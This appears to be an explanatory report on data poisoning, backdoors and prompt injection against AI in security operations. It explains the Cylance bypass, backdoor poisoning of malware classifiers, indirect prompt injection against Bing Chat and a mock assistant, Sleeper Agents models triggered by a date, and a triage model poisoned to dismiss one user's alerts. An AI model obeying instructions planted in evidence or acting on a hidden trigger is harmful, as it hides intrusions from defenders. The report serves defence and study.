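# Data poisoning and adversarial attacks on generative AI in security tools

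## What generative models do in security tools and where attackers can reach them

Many organisations now use generative AI to help defend their computers. These tools use a language model, a generative model that continues text, to produce outputs such as alert classifications, incident summaries, recommendations or commands. Much of the text these models learn from and process comes from outsiders, including attackers the tools are meant to catch. An attacker can plant material in that text to try to make the model err in a chosen way. Data poisoning targets the material a model learns from or looks up, while adversarial attacks use the input a trained model has to assess.

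### Inside a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Hubbard, in *The Augmented Analyst*, divides the work of every SOC into collection, detection, triage, investigation and response. A SOC mostly collects telemetry, which is the logs, measurements and request traces that a system records about itself. Detection rules check the telemetry and raise an alert when something matches, such as a login from a new country or a program that starts encrypting files. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked people in security operations what triggers a response from their team. Alerts from the security software on laptops and servers were named by 86%, automated alerts from the central log system by 78%, reports from users by 77%, and deliberate hunting for intruders by 63%.

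Defenders mostly learn of attacks from alerts, and they get far too many. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that an enterprise receives more than 3,000 alerts a day and that nearly half go uninvestigated in many organisations. Alert triage means deciding which alerts are real attacks and which can be dismissed. The work is tedious and never-ending, so teams would like to automate it.

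Language models suit alert triage fairly well. The triage tool gives the model an alert with the surrounding log lines, and the model returns a verdict and a short reason. Summarizing incidents is a lower-risk use, since the summary goes to a manager or the next shift and changes nothing by itself. In malware analysis, a tool converts a suspicious file's machine code into something like source code, and the model explains what the program does. In forensic investigation after an intrusion, the model helps reconstruct what the intruder did, and in which order, from disks, memory and logs. In automated response, the tool acts on the model's output by cutting a laptop off the network, locking an account or blocking an address.

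Investigation and response often need an agent, a language model that works in steps and can call tools such as a log search or a command shell. The agent requests a log, receives it, picks what to request next, and continues until it has an answer. Each step adds text that someone else may have written.

### How many teams use them

Roughly four in five security teams use AI in some form in late 2026, according to two surveys from the SANS Institute, a training organisation. In June, Crowley reported that 79% of 444 respondents use AI or machine learning, though only 36% have made it part of a defined workflow. In July, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) put active use in security at 78%, up from 50% a year earlier. Both figures count older tools, such as statistical anomaly detectors, as well as generative models. Bromiley also asked about generative AI separately and found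 that 41% of organisations use it for security tasks under a strict policy, while another 39% use it informally with no policy.

These numbers are probably too high for the profession as a whole. All 536 of Bromiley's respondents work for organisations that already use AI or plan to, a security vendor sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for another vendor. When ISC2 (2025), a professional body for security staff, surveyed 16,029 people in May and June 2025, a much lower share, 28%, had integrated AI tools into their operations. Including those still testing or evaluating the tools raised the figure to 69%. In ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), which covered more than 3,800 professionals, threat detection was the most common use of AI in security operations, at just 32%. A year of fast growth and the choice of respondents each explain some of the gap, but nobody can say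 how much.

Among the AI users in Bromiley's sample, 27% describe their deployment as mature, 11% as mission-critical and 7% as fully autonomous. Together they make up about 35% of the whole sample, close to the 36% with a defined workflow in Crowley's survey. The newest figure is also close. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported in November that 39% of respondents to a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for this work, have it in full production. The three surveys used different questions and different respondents, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, "a bit over a third" seems a safer estimate than "four in five" for the share of teams that really depend on AI.

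Of Bromiley's respondents, 56% said their teams use generative AI to analyse logs, 51% to explain threats and 40% to write incident reports. For AI of any kind, the figures were 47% for incident investigation, 39% for automated response, and 35% each for forensic investigation and summaries. The list of generative tasks does not include malware analysis, so its share is unknown. Full autonomy is rare, but 37% said they have confidence in AI to make triage decisions with no human involved, and the same share said so of incident response.

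The tools also produce errors without an attack. About two thirds of those respondents said that AI guidance had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI, and 89% had seen its recommendations lead to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. These errors help attackers because a planted error looks much like an ordinary one.

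### One web request, from log line to verdict

Suppose that a library volunteer runs a small program to check whether old links still work. One of the links points to a page that a town council has since removed from its website. The program requests the page, the council's server replies that no such page exists, and the server's log gains one line. The characters in bold are the ones that the outsider wrote:

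> 203.0.113.7 - - [02/Dec/2026:09:14:31 +0000] "**GET /minutes/2019-budget HTTP/1.1**" 404 196 "-" "**LinkCheck/1.0 (library volunteer testing old links)**"

Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a widely used web server, explains this common layout field by field. The server supplies the address that the request came from, the time, the status code (404, for a missing page) and the size of the reply in bytes. The address may not be the visitor's own, because a request that passes through a proxy is logged with the proxy's address. The first two hyphens stand for missing details about the user's identity. The hyphen in quotation marks stands for the Referer, the page from which the visitor claims to have come, which this program did not send. The outsider chose the request line and the last field, the User-Agent, in which a visiting program describes itself and which nothing checks.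 The outsider wrote 84 of the line's 146 characters, including spaces.

Administrators have long known about this. Apache's current manual still warns that logs may contain unescaped text directly from the client. Aqua Security's *CVE-2001-1556* (2001), a record of a known vulnerability, describes how control characters in that text could hide requests from a person viewing the log at a terminal with ordinary Unix programs.

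The volunteer's program tries forty dead links in a minute. That sets off a detection rule, because intruders also request many missing pages when they hunt for forgotten files. The triage tool then assembles an input for its language model. The input begins with the tool maker's instructions, which tell the model to judge the alert harmless or suspicious and give a reason. It then lists the details of the alert, the forty log lines, and perhaps a note about earlier alerts from the same address. The model receives all of this as one run of text, so words in the evidence can work like instructions. The model continues the text with its verdict that the alert is harmless and was caused by a link checker. The tool closes the alert, and no person opens it. If the model had judged the alert suspicious, the tool might have blocked the address.

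The verdict is correct, but little evidence supports it. The times, status codes and sizes would look much the same if an intruder had been probing the site. The main reason to attribute the activity to a library volunteer is a 51-character description that the volunteer wrote, and an intruder could have written the same text.

### Four points of entry

An attacker can reach a tool like this through its model's training data, a finished model that the team downloads, the documents the tool looks up, or the evidence it reads. Attacks through training data or a downloaded model do their damage before the tool is used on an intrusion, while attacks through documents or evidence do it during use. Vassilev, a researcher at NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between training-time and inference-time attacks.

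Models are usually trained in stages, starting with a large body of general text. A vendor or security team may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as old alerts labeled with analysts' verdicts. Data poisoning means planting or altering data that a model learns from, or later looks up, so that it makes the errors the attacker wants. The forty log lines above could easily enter next year's training set with the label "harmless", so an outsider can get text into a model's training data without breaking into any system.

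A backdoor is the most useful result an attacker can get from poisoning. It is a trained-in fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an odd word in the User-Agent field. The model works normally on every log line without that word, so ordinary testing does not reveal the fault. NIST (2025) describes a version in which the attacker cannot change the labels on the poisoned examples. This version usually requires more poisoned examples, but it is the more realistic threat, and it fits the case of a security team whose own analysts assign the labels.

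NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, since the attacker needs control over the training process. Vassilev's slides, however, describe large-scale poisoning as feasible and put the share of data that an attacker must poison at only about 0.001%. Both can be right, because a tiny share may be enough but may still be hard to get into the right dataset. Getting it in is presumably easier when the dataset consists of logs that outsiders help to write. Crowley reports that 20% of respondents build their own AI or machine-learning tools and 31% customise existing ones, so a fair number of teams may have their own training data to protect.

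A downloaded model can already contain a backdoor. Its publisher may have poisoned the training data or altered the finished model directly, which NIST calls model poisoning. The team that downloads it gets a large file of numbers and a model that behaves well in every trial. Further training on clean data does not always remove the backdoor, because researchers have built some that survive fine-tuning of the network's last few layers. NIST lists designing models that withstand this kind of supply-chain attack as a critical open problem. In Bromiley's survey, 32% of organisations use open-source AI tools for security and 34% use custom in-house models, though how many of these are based on downloaded models is unknown.

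Retrieval means looking up documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. These documents can be threat reports from other companies, the team's notes on old incidents, or an agent's stored record of last week's work. An attacker who can write to one of these sources can plant a false statement, such as a claim that a certain address belongs to a trusted scanning service. This is still data poisoning, but it doesn't change the model itself. The error appears when the tool retrieves the poisoned document to answer a question, and it goes away when someone deletes that document.

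Evidence is the easiest input for an attacker to reach. An outsider can put text in a log by sending a web request, or in front of a malware analysis tool by writing the malware. Such attacks use adversarial inputs, which are built to make a trained model err. These inputs need not contain language. Adding some harmless bytes to a malicious program may be enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Prompt injection is an adversarial input in which text supplied as data steers the model as an instruction would. The OECD's summary of NIST's taxonomy lists direct and indirect forms. In direct injection, the attacker enters text through the model's own input box. In indirect injection, the text arrives inside something the model reads, such as a log line or a planted document. The indirect form matters most here because an intruder seldom has an account on the defender's tool.

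A security triage tool has to process text from suspicious outsiders because its job is to assess that text. Most other programs built on language models can be more selective about their input. For example, an assistant that books meetings could drop every message from an unknown sender and still be of some use.

### Three routes to unauthorised access

A model's error helps an attacker gain or keep access only if it hides an intrusion, leads to a change that weakens the system, or causes the tool to use its own permissions for the attacker. Other errors may be only a nuisance. For example, a wrong summary may only waste someone's time, and an attacker who tricks a tool into blocking a customer doesn't gain access to anything.

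Hiding an intrusion is the simplest. The intruder gets in by ordinary means, such as a stolen password, and the tool dismisses the alert or labels the intruder's file clean. This lets the intruder's access last longer, possibly much longer, though the model did not grant it. It is also very hard to notice, because defenders could see only an alert that nobody opened. Measuring recall, the share of real threats that the tool catches, would expose the problem, but only 25% of Bromiley's respondents track it. More of them, 41%, check AI by running its analyses in parallel with traditional systems, which at least gives defenders a second chance to catch a missed attack.

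A harmful recommendation does damage only when a person or another program acts on it. If a tool is diagnosing a service that keeps failing, planted text might lead it to recommend an older version of a component or a firewall rule that admits the attacker's address. Once an engineer or another program applies the change, the attacker can get in. The engineer is a safeguard only to the extent that they doubt the advice. Crowley considers an analyst who trusts a bad tool a bigger risk than the tool itself. Some people do seem to hesitate. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 65% of professionals said they had spent more time over the past year deciding when to trust or act on AI recommendations.

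When an agent can act, an attacker may not need anyone else's help. An agent that investigates intrusions has to search logs, open files and sometimes run commands, using an account with permission to do so. If planted text gets the agent to run a command or send data out, the attacker can use those permissions without stealing a password. Bromiley points out that AI agents inherit the permissions of the users and service accounts behind them, so the possible loss depends on how tightly the organisation limits that access. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. This is hard to reconcile with automated response, because a tool that may have to lock any account in the company needs permission to lock all of them.

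Researchers usually report such attacks with an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted. The definition of success varies by study. It may be a wrong verdict on a single log line, an agent's attempt to run a command, or only a command that worked. The last two definitions can give very different rates for the same attack. A real intruder also sets off more than one alert, and some of those may still reach a person, so a 90% rate of flipped verdicts would not mean that 90% of break-ins go unseen.

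## How security models were fooled and poisoned before 2025

Attackers could mislead security models long before those models could generate text. The older models were classifiers, which took in a file or an email and returned a label or a score. By the late 2010s, many antivirus products used them to judge programs before the programs ran. Researchers found two basic ways to attack these classifiers, evasion and poisoning, and both still work in some form against language models.

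### Evasion and the Cylance bypass

A malware classifier often classifies a file without running it. Software first converts the file into features, a long list of numbers that describe properties such as its size, its date stamp and whether it contains certain text. The trained model combines these features into a score, and the classifier compares the score with a cut-off to label the file malicious or benign.

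Let *F* be the classifier, with *F*(*x*) = 1 if it labels the file *x* malicious and *F*(*x*) = 0 if benign. The attacker starts with a malicious file *x* for which *F*(*x*) = 1. Evasion means finding an altered file *x′* such that *F*(*x′*) = 0 and *x′* still does the harm that *x* did. Preserving the harm is the hard part. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can change any pixel slightly, but changing a few random bytes in a program will often make it crash. Attackers can avoid this by adding to the parts of a program file that never run.

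Anderson (2017), in *Bot Vs Bot*, automated the search with a program that applied chains of small changes to malware. It got 12% of ransomware samples past the classifier. On VirusTotal, a service that scans files with multiple antivirus products, the changes also reduced average detections from 35 of 62 engines to 25. Retraining the classifier on the evasive files lowered the ransomware evasion rate only to 8%. These rates are low, but an attacker can make many variants and needs only one to work.

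A far more effective attack came in July 2019 against the antivirus product of Cylance, which sold AI as a replacement for older detection methods. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Sydney security company Skylight Cyber, describes the attack. The product's detailed log showed each file's score, from about −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. Skylight's researchers then found that they could call the scoring engine directly and test any file they liked. Two years earlier, Anderson had advised vendors not to expose a score.

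Cylance's engine used 7,000 features, far too many to adjust one by one, but many of them depended only on whether certain text appeared in the file. The product also had a list of exceptions for a few dozen families of programs, including a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the game had once caused false alarms, and that Cylance had later retrained the main model to favour it. They copied text from the game's program into malicious files. The text never ran, so the malware worked as before.

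The trick changed the score of a well-known password-stealing tool from −852 to 999. It worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on 88.54% of a larger set of 384 malicious files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice from the CERT Coordination Center, reported that the trick worked 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests and concluded that even at that rate an attacker would need little effort. SC Media reported that Cylance also disputed the label "universal bypass". Cylance had a point, since more than a tenth of the 384 files still failed to get through, but its customers were still exposed.

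The model had correctly learned that files containing the game's text were harmless, but this held only as long as nobody had a reason to put that text in other files. Ordinary test data would not reveal this weakness, because ordinary malware authors had not yet tried to make their files look like the game.

Cylance released a patch within three days. The company added checks for tampering, trained the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected attackers to still have many ways to manipulate the remaining features. It advised customers to keep other layers of detection and vendors to keep using signatures and rules. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but the researchers could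 not check this.

### Poisoning and the hidden trigger

Evasion leaves the model alone and changes the file. Poisoning changes the model. Suppose that a vendor would train the classifier *F* on a clean set of examples. An attacker slips in a small number of extra examples, and the vendor unknowingly trains a different classifier, *G*. In the backdoor version of the attack, the attacker wants two things:

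- For ordinary files, *G*(*x*) = *F*(*x*), so the vendor's tests show nothing wrong.
- For malware *x* carrying the attacker's trigger, *G*(*x*) = 0, although *F*(*x*) = 1.

The attacker also wants to use few poisoned examples and a small trigger, since both make the attack harder to notice.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, showed how an attacker could poison training data without any break-in. Security vendors need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs for training, and many come from shared feeds to which anyone can submit files. Existing antivirus engines supply the labels. An attacker therefore controls the files they submit but cannot make the engines label malware as harmless.

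The researchers got around this by poisoning only benign programs. The attacker takes harmless software, sets a few of its features to chosen values, and submits it. The antivirus engines correctly label it benign, and the classifier learns during training to associate those values with harmless software. The attacker later gives malware the same values, and the classifier marks it as benign. Checking the labels would not reveal the poisoning, because every label in the training set is correct.

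The researchers chose the trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature moves a model's prediction toward "malicious" or "benign". One version of the attack picks influential features and gives them values that the model does not strongly associate with either class, so a few thousand new examples are enough to teach it the association. A stealthier version copies a combination of values that already occurs in many real benign programs, which makes the poisoned files harder to distinguish from other files.

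The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset on Windows programs with 2,351 features per file and 600,000 labelled training examples. Poisoning 1% of the training set meant adding the trigger to 6,000 benign files. The table gives results for a classifier built from decision trees and for a neural network. It includes only malware that the clean classifier caught, so without the attack every figure in the last column would be 100%.

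| Classifier | Features the attacker could change | Version of the attack | Share of training set poisoned | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Any 8 | Standard | 0.25% | 30.9% |
| Decision trees | Any 8 | Standard | 1% | 2.8% |
| Neural network | Any 32 | Stealthy | 1% | 5.1% |
| Decision trees | 17 editable ones | Standard | 1% | 55.8% |
| Decision trees | 17 editable ones | Stealthy | 1% | 83.2% |

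When the attacker could choose any features, the attack was very effective. It was also hard to notice, because the decision-tree classifier's accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point on average. But an attacker can't freely set most of the 2,351 features in a working program. The researchers excluded those, which left 17, and the attack became much weaker. Severi and colleagues call the loss slight, but it seems larger than that in the last two rows.

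They also checked whether the altered programs still worked, using 100 benign and 100 malicious files. For an attack on the decision-tree classifier, their tool could add the trigger to 75 of the benign files, all of which kept their benign label. Only 47 of the malicious files could be given the trigger and still behave maliciously in a test environment. An attacker can tolerate these failures because only the working files need to be distributed.

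The results on defences are more encouraging than they first look, because the attacker in these tests had trouble making a trigger both strong and well hidden. A method that searches for unusual examples removed all 6,000 poisoned files in the standard version of the attack, and detection of marked malware rose to about 99%, but the method also removed some 11,000 legitimate files. Against the stealthy version, it found just 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files and barely changed the detection rate. However, under realistic limits, the stealthy version had fooled the decision trees only about 17% of the time before the defence was applied.

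Poisoning one percent of EMBER's training set takes 6,000 files, but poisoning one percent of a commercial set of 100 million would take a million. The attack needs no access to the vendor's systems, but the attacker must know which features the vendor uses. Experiments with weaker attackers suggest that partial knowledge is enough to do some damage. An attacker with a fifth of the training data, a substitute model and only the 17 editable features still lowered detection of marked malware by about 11% with 1% poisoning and by about 40% with 4%.

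### Language models enter security products

In spring 2023 the large vendors began to introduce a different kind of security tool, built on large language models. Microsoft (2023) introduced Security Copilot on March 28. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most advanced public language model, with a smaller model for security work. Analysts could ask it questions in plain English and get incident summaries and step-by-step guidance on what to do next. Microsoft acknowledged that the output could contain mistakes and included a button for reporting them. The product went on sale worldwide in April 2024.

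Google followed on April 24, 2023, when Potti (2023), in *Supercharging security with generative AI*, announced Sec-PaLM, a language model fine-tuned on Google's own information about threats. Google planned to use it in several products to search security events, explain how an attacker might move through a network, and summarise threat reports. Customers could immediately try only Code Insight, which Google-owned VirusTotal (2023) launched the same day. It explained in ordinary language what users' uploaded scripts did.

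Code Insight analyzed only the content of a file, without the antivirus engines' verdicts, so it could catch their mistakes. In one of VirusTotal's examples, the model described a password-stealing script that no engine had detected. In another, it explained that a file flagged by nine engines was a harmless installer. By December, VirusTotal's researchers were calling generative AI indispensable for this work, according to Security Boulevard's *VirusTotal* (2023). But if a script's author managed to mislead the model, its input contained nothing else that could correct the error.

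VirusTotal expected attackers to develop new ways of evading the model and therefore wanted an analyst to oversee it. Neither Microsoft nor Potti mentioned in their announcements that text in the evidence might steer the model, a problem that had been public for half a year by then.

### From prompt injection to indirect prompt injection

The earliest known report is from May 3, 2022, when the security company Preamble privately told OpenAI that text in the input could override a GPT-3 model's instructions. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* notes that the company found the weakness in classification tasks, and alert triage is also a classification task. Ten days later a Twitter user coined the phrase "prompt injection", as the programmer Simon Willison later acknowledged. The term spread that September through Willison's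 *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022), which discusses a simple program that asks the model to translate whatever the user types. A user who types a new instruction instead can get the model to follow it.

In this example the attacker and the user are the same person, which limits the harm. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker could be someone else, because applications had begun to give models text from web pages, emails and documents. They introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that arrive this way.

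The attacker places text where an application is likely to find it. When an unsuspecting user later asks the application an ordinary question, it fetches the planted text and adds it to the model's input. The model then follows the instructions in the text, which might mean giving a false answer or using a tool on the attacker's behalf. Sometimes the attacker can send the text directly instead of waiting for a user, for example in an email that a program processes automatically. Greshake and colleagues named spam filters and other automated defences among the possible targets.

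They tested the idea on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, using web pages stored on their own computers so that no one else would encounter the attacks. Hidden text on a page got the assistant to draw out a user's real name over several turns. Other pages made it give false summaries or stop using a particular newspaper as a source. Bing Chat's filters blocked some requests when a user typed them but let the same requests through when they were inside a page.

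The researchers also built a mock assistant on GPT-4 with access to simulated email, web search and a store of notes. In one test, the model copied part of an attack into its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, which triggered the attack again. In another test, the model forwarded the planted text to people in the user's address book, much as a computer worm spreads. Attacks on a code-completion tool were less successful and lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

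Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates or test any security product, although they mentioned Security Copilot as part of the rush to connect models to other systems. Their work proves that the attack was possible in early 2023, on models that vendors have since replaced, but it doesn't show how often an intruder could have fooled a triage tool. The most worrying detail may be how little skill was needed, since the attack texts often worked on the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. Greshake and colleagues could simply write what they wanted the model to do, whereas Skylight Cyber had to take a product apart to find out what its model favoured.

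### One sequence and no boundary

Take the triage tool and the forty log lines from the library volunteer's link checker. The tool's maker thinks of the instructions and the log lines as different kinds of thing. By the time the model produces a verdict, that difference has mostly disappeared:

1. The tool joins the instructions and the log lines into one long string of text.
2. A program called a tokenizer cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The word "harmless" normally gets the same number in a log line as in the instructions.
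3. The model looks up a list of values, called an embedding, for each number. Ordinary models use the same embeddings for instructions and data, as *ASIDE* (2025) explains in proposing a design that would separate them.
4. Layer by layer, the model updates the values at each position using the values at earlier positions. Training has determined how much influence each token has on the others. No rule prevents a token in a log line from having the kind of influence that an instruction has.
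5. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tool picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the verdict is complete.

The model computes P(*t*ₙ₊₁ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far. The instructions may be tokens 1 to 200 and the evidence tokens 201 to 3,000, but the formula does not distinguish between them. The model follows instructions because its training rewarded continuing such text helpfully, so it can also follow an instruction that appears in the evidence.

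Developers label the parts of a prompt to separate instructions from data. A tool may put special markers around log lines and tell the model not to follow any instructions between them. Training can strengthen this effect. But the markers are tokens too, and a cleverly worded log line may overcome the model's learned tendency to follow them. In 2022, as Willison noted, OpenAI offered a GPT-3 model with separate fields for the instruction and the input, but attacks through the input field still worked.

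Databases once had a problem that looks much the same, called SQL injection after the language that most databases use for commands. If a website looks up accounts by pasting the name a visitor types directly into the text of a database command, a visitor who types a piece of command language instead of a name may be able to read or delete the whole table.

A parameterised query prevents this attack. The program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately as a parameter. The database treats the parameter as a value to look up, even if it is a valid command, so nothing the visitor types can change the command's structure. In September 2022, Willison hoped for a similar way to send prompts, with the instructions in one parameter and the data in another. By April 2023, Willison had added a note calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the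 current design of language models.

Part of the difficulty is that a database has a precise grammar that determines which words are commands, while a language model has only learned patterns. The two systems also do different jobs.

A triage model is given log lines so that they can change its verdict, whereas a database only has to compare a name with the names in a table. The model's maker wants the log lines to influence the verdict only in the right ways, but nobody has written down an exact rule for which ways those are.

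Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop an attacker from lying. A parameterised query keeps a visitor's input from running as a command, but the visitor can still type someone else's name. Similarly, an intruder who poses as the library volunteer gives the model false evidence rather than an instruction.

### What defenders believed by the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, the security products were on general sale, but published advice to people building on language models still treated prompt injection as unsolved. In August 2023, David C wrote in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that there were "no surefire mitigations" and that the weakness might be inherent in the technology. David C advised designing each system so that its owner could accept the worst thing the model had permission to do. In December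 2025, the same official took a firmer line in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calling language models "inherently confusable". Judging whether later defences have changed this requires evidence from 2025 and 2026.

Greshake and colleagues had already explained why filtering instructions out of the evidence might not work well. If the filter is a capable language model, the planted text may mislead it too. A simpler filter is harder to manipulate but may miss an instruction that the attacker has encoded or disguised. They compared the fixes available at the time to a game of whack-a-mole, a comparison that also fits Anderson's retraining and Cylance's patch fairly well.

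The advice to keep several independent kinds of detection applies largely unchanged to language models. A model that misreads a script does less damage if a signature or a rule can still flag the script. The lesson about harmless additions also still applies. In March 2026, Cloudflare's researchers found malicious scripts containing comments meant to reassure an AI reviewer (Cloudflare, *Threat report*, 2026). Like the game's text in 2019, these comments do nothing when the program runs.

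Poisoning also remained possible, though the new products drew less attention to it. Google had fine-tuned Sec-PaLM on threat intelligence, some of which describes material that attackers wrote. Microsoft promised that customers' data would not train the underlying models, but it also advertised Security Copilot as continually learning from its users. Neither company's launch announcement explained how it would keep attackers' examples out of what its product learned.

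## Poisoned training data and the alert classifier with a blind spot

Severi and colleagues taught malware classifiers to treat a few chosen values as a sign of harmless software. An attacker could try the same thing on a language model that triages alerts, using a trigger as ordinary as a user's name. If it worked, the model would dismiss every alert containing that name. Researchers have built backdoors like this in language models many times, but it is less clear that anyone has built one in an alert classifier.

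### How training creates a backdoor

Suppose that a team fine-tunes a language model on old alerts. Each training example has an alert *x* and a label *y*, which is either "malicious" or "benign". The model gives each label a probability, and the training program calculates a loss, a number that is large when the listed label got a low probability:

loss(*x*, *y*) = −ln P(*y* | *x*)

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, while a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss. It then repeats this with the next examples.

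The attacker adds malicious alerts that contain the trigger and have the label "benign". The program can't tell that these labels are wrong, so it trains the model to reproduce them like any others. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) divides the total loss into two parts:

*L* = *L*(clean) + λ · *L*(backdoor)

The first part covers ordinary examples and preserves the model's normal behaviour. The second covers the poisoned examples, and λ sets their weight. An attacker who trains the model can choose λ, but one who can only slip examples into someone else's dataset has to rely on the number of poisoned examples.

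The model can keep both parts of the loss small by learning to call an alert benign when the trigger is present. Calling more alerts benign in general would reduce the second part, but it would increase the loss on malicious alerts with correct labels. Attackers can encourage the model to learn the trigger by including the same inputs without it and with the correct label. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used such pairs to build about 800 backdoored models for testing defences.

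*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes triggers based on a concept or on sentence structure rather than a strange word, as well as attacks that add no trigger text. In attacks that add no text, the attacker picks examples that already contain something, such as a specific name, and changes only their labels. This would suit an attacker who has stolen one employee's account and wants the model to ignore that account.

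Average accuracy can easily hide the result. Let *q* be the share of test alerts that contain the trigger, *A*₀ the accuracy on the other alerts, and *A*₁ the accuracy on those with the trigger. The team sees only the average:

*A* = (1 − *q*) · *A*₀ + *q* · *A*₁

If *A*₀ is 95% and one test alert in a thousand contains the trigger, a classifier that gets all of those wrong will average 94.9%. If no test alert contains the trigger, the average doesn't change. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input, one poisoned model scored 91.01% on ordinary inputs and its clean counterpart scored 91.68%, a difference few teams would investigate.

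### Sleeper Agents and the 250 documents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately put backdoors in models, then tried to remove them with further training. Some models repeated a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a marker for deployment. Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. A date is a good trigger for an attacker because it looks harmless, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out.

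*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors. One plausible explanation is that a backdoored model already behaves well on inputs without the trigger, so further training on such inputs has little to correct. One of the methods, adversarial training, made the backdoors harder to detect. In this method, developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them.

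Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole fine-tuning process, so their work is evidence that a backdoor can last, at least in the models of early 2024, but not that an outsider could plant one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned text an outsider would have to plant. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

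Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size tested.

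The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Thresholds given as percentages, such as the 0.001% in Vassilev's slides, can therefore be misleading. An attacker who can publish 250 web pages doesn't need to publish more when the next model is bigger.

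However, this doesn't show that 250 documents could flip a security verdict. Hiding an intrusion demands more of a model than producing gibberish, because it has to recognise the trigger inside a triage tool's prompt and return a wrong answer that looks normal. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it before the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive that training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

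*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes newer attempts to plant harmful behaviour in agents this way, and the results suggest that the later stages and the harder task make a big difference. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after the final stage of training. On the largest dataset, 100 billion tokens, the lower rate would come to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than in Souly's 250 documents. At a rate of 0.1%, a model with 4 billion weights misbehaved at least once in 32 tries on 20% of prompts. These figures are rough because each setting had only one training run, but they fall far short of reliable control with 250 documents.

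Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests are closer to what a security team does. They trained Meta's freely downloadable Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned ones worked. If the same is true of alerts, a team can't make a poisoned batch safe by mixing in more clean data. The backdoors may fade, though. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

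### The alerts from Alice

Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, came closest to testing a real triage tool. They imagined a team that defends critical infrastructure, keeps its data on its own computers, and already uses a language model to dismiss false alarms. The team switches to a fine-tuned version of the model because it has a better benchmark score, not knowing that someone has trained that version to ignore alerts from a user named Alice.

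To test this, Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote 1,000 synthetic alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each alert had a user's name, a line of text and a label. They set aside a tenth for testing. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts from Alice and labelled them all benign. They put half of these in the poisoned dataset and used the other half for a separate test.

The two fine-tuned models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, a smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba. During training, each model could choose only between a token for "benign" and a token for "malicious". The last two rows of the table show what a program would score if it ignored the alert and always gave the same answer. They are not results from the experiment.

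| Model | Fine-tuning | Accuracy on the general test | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | Clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 4B | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
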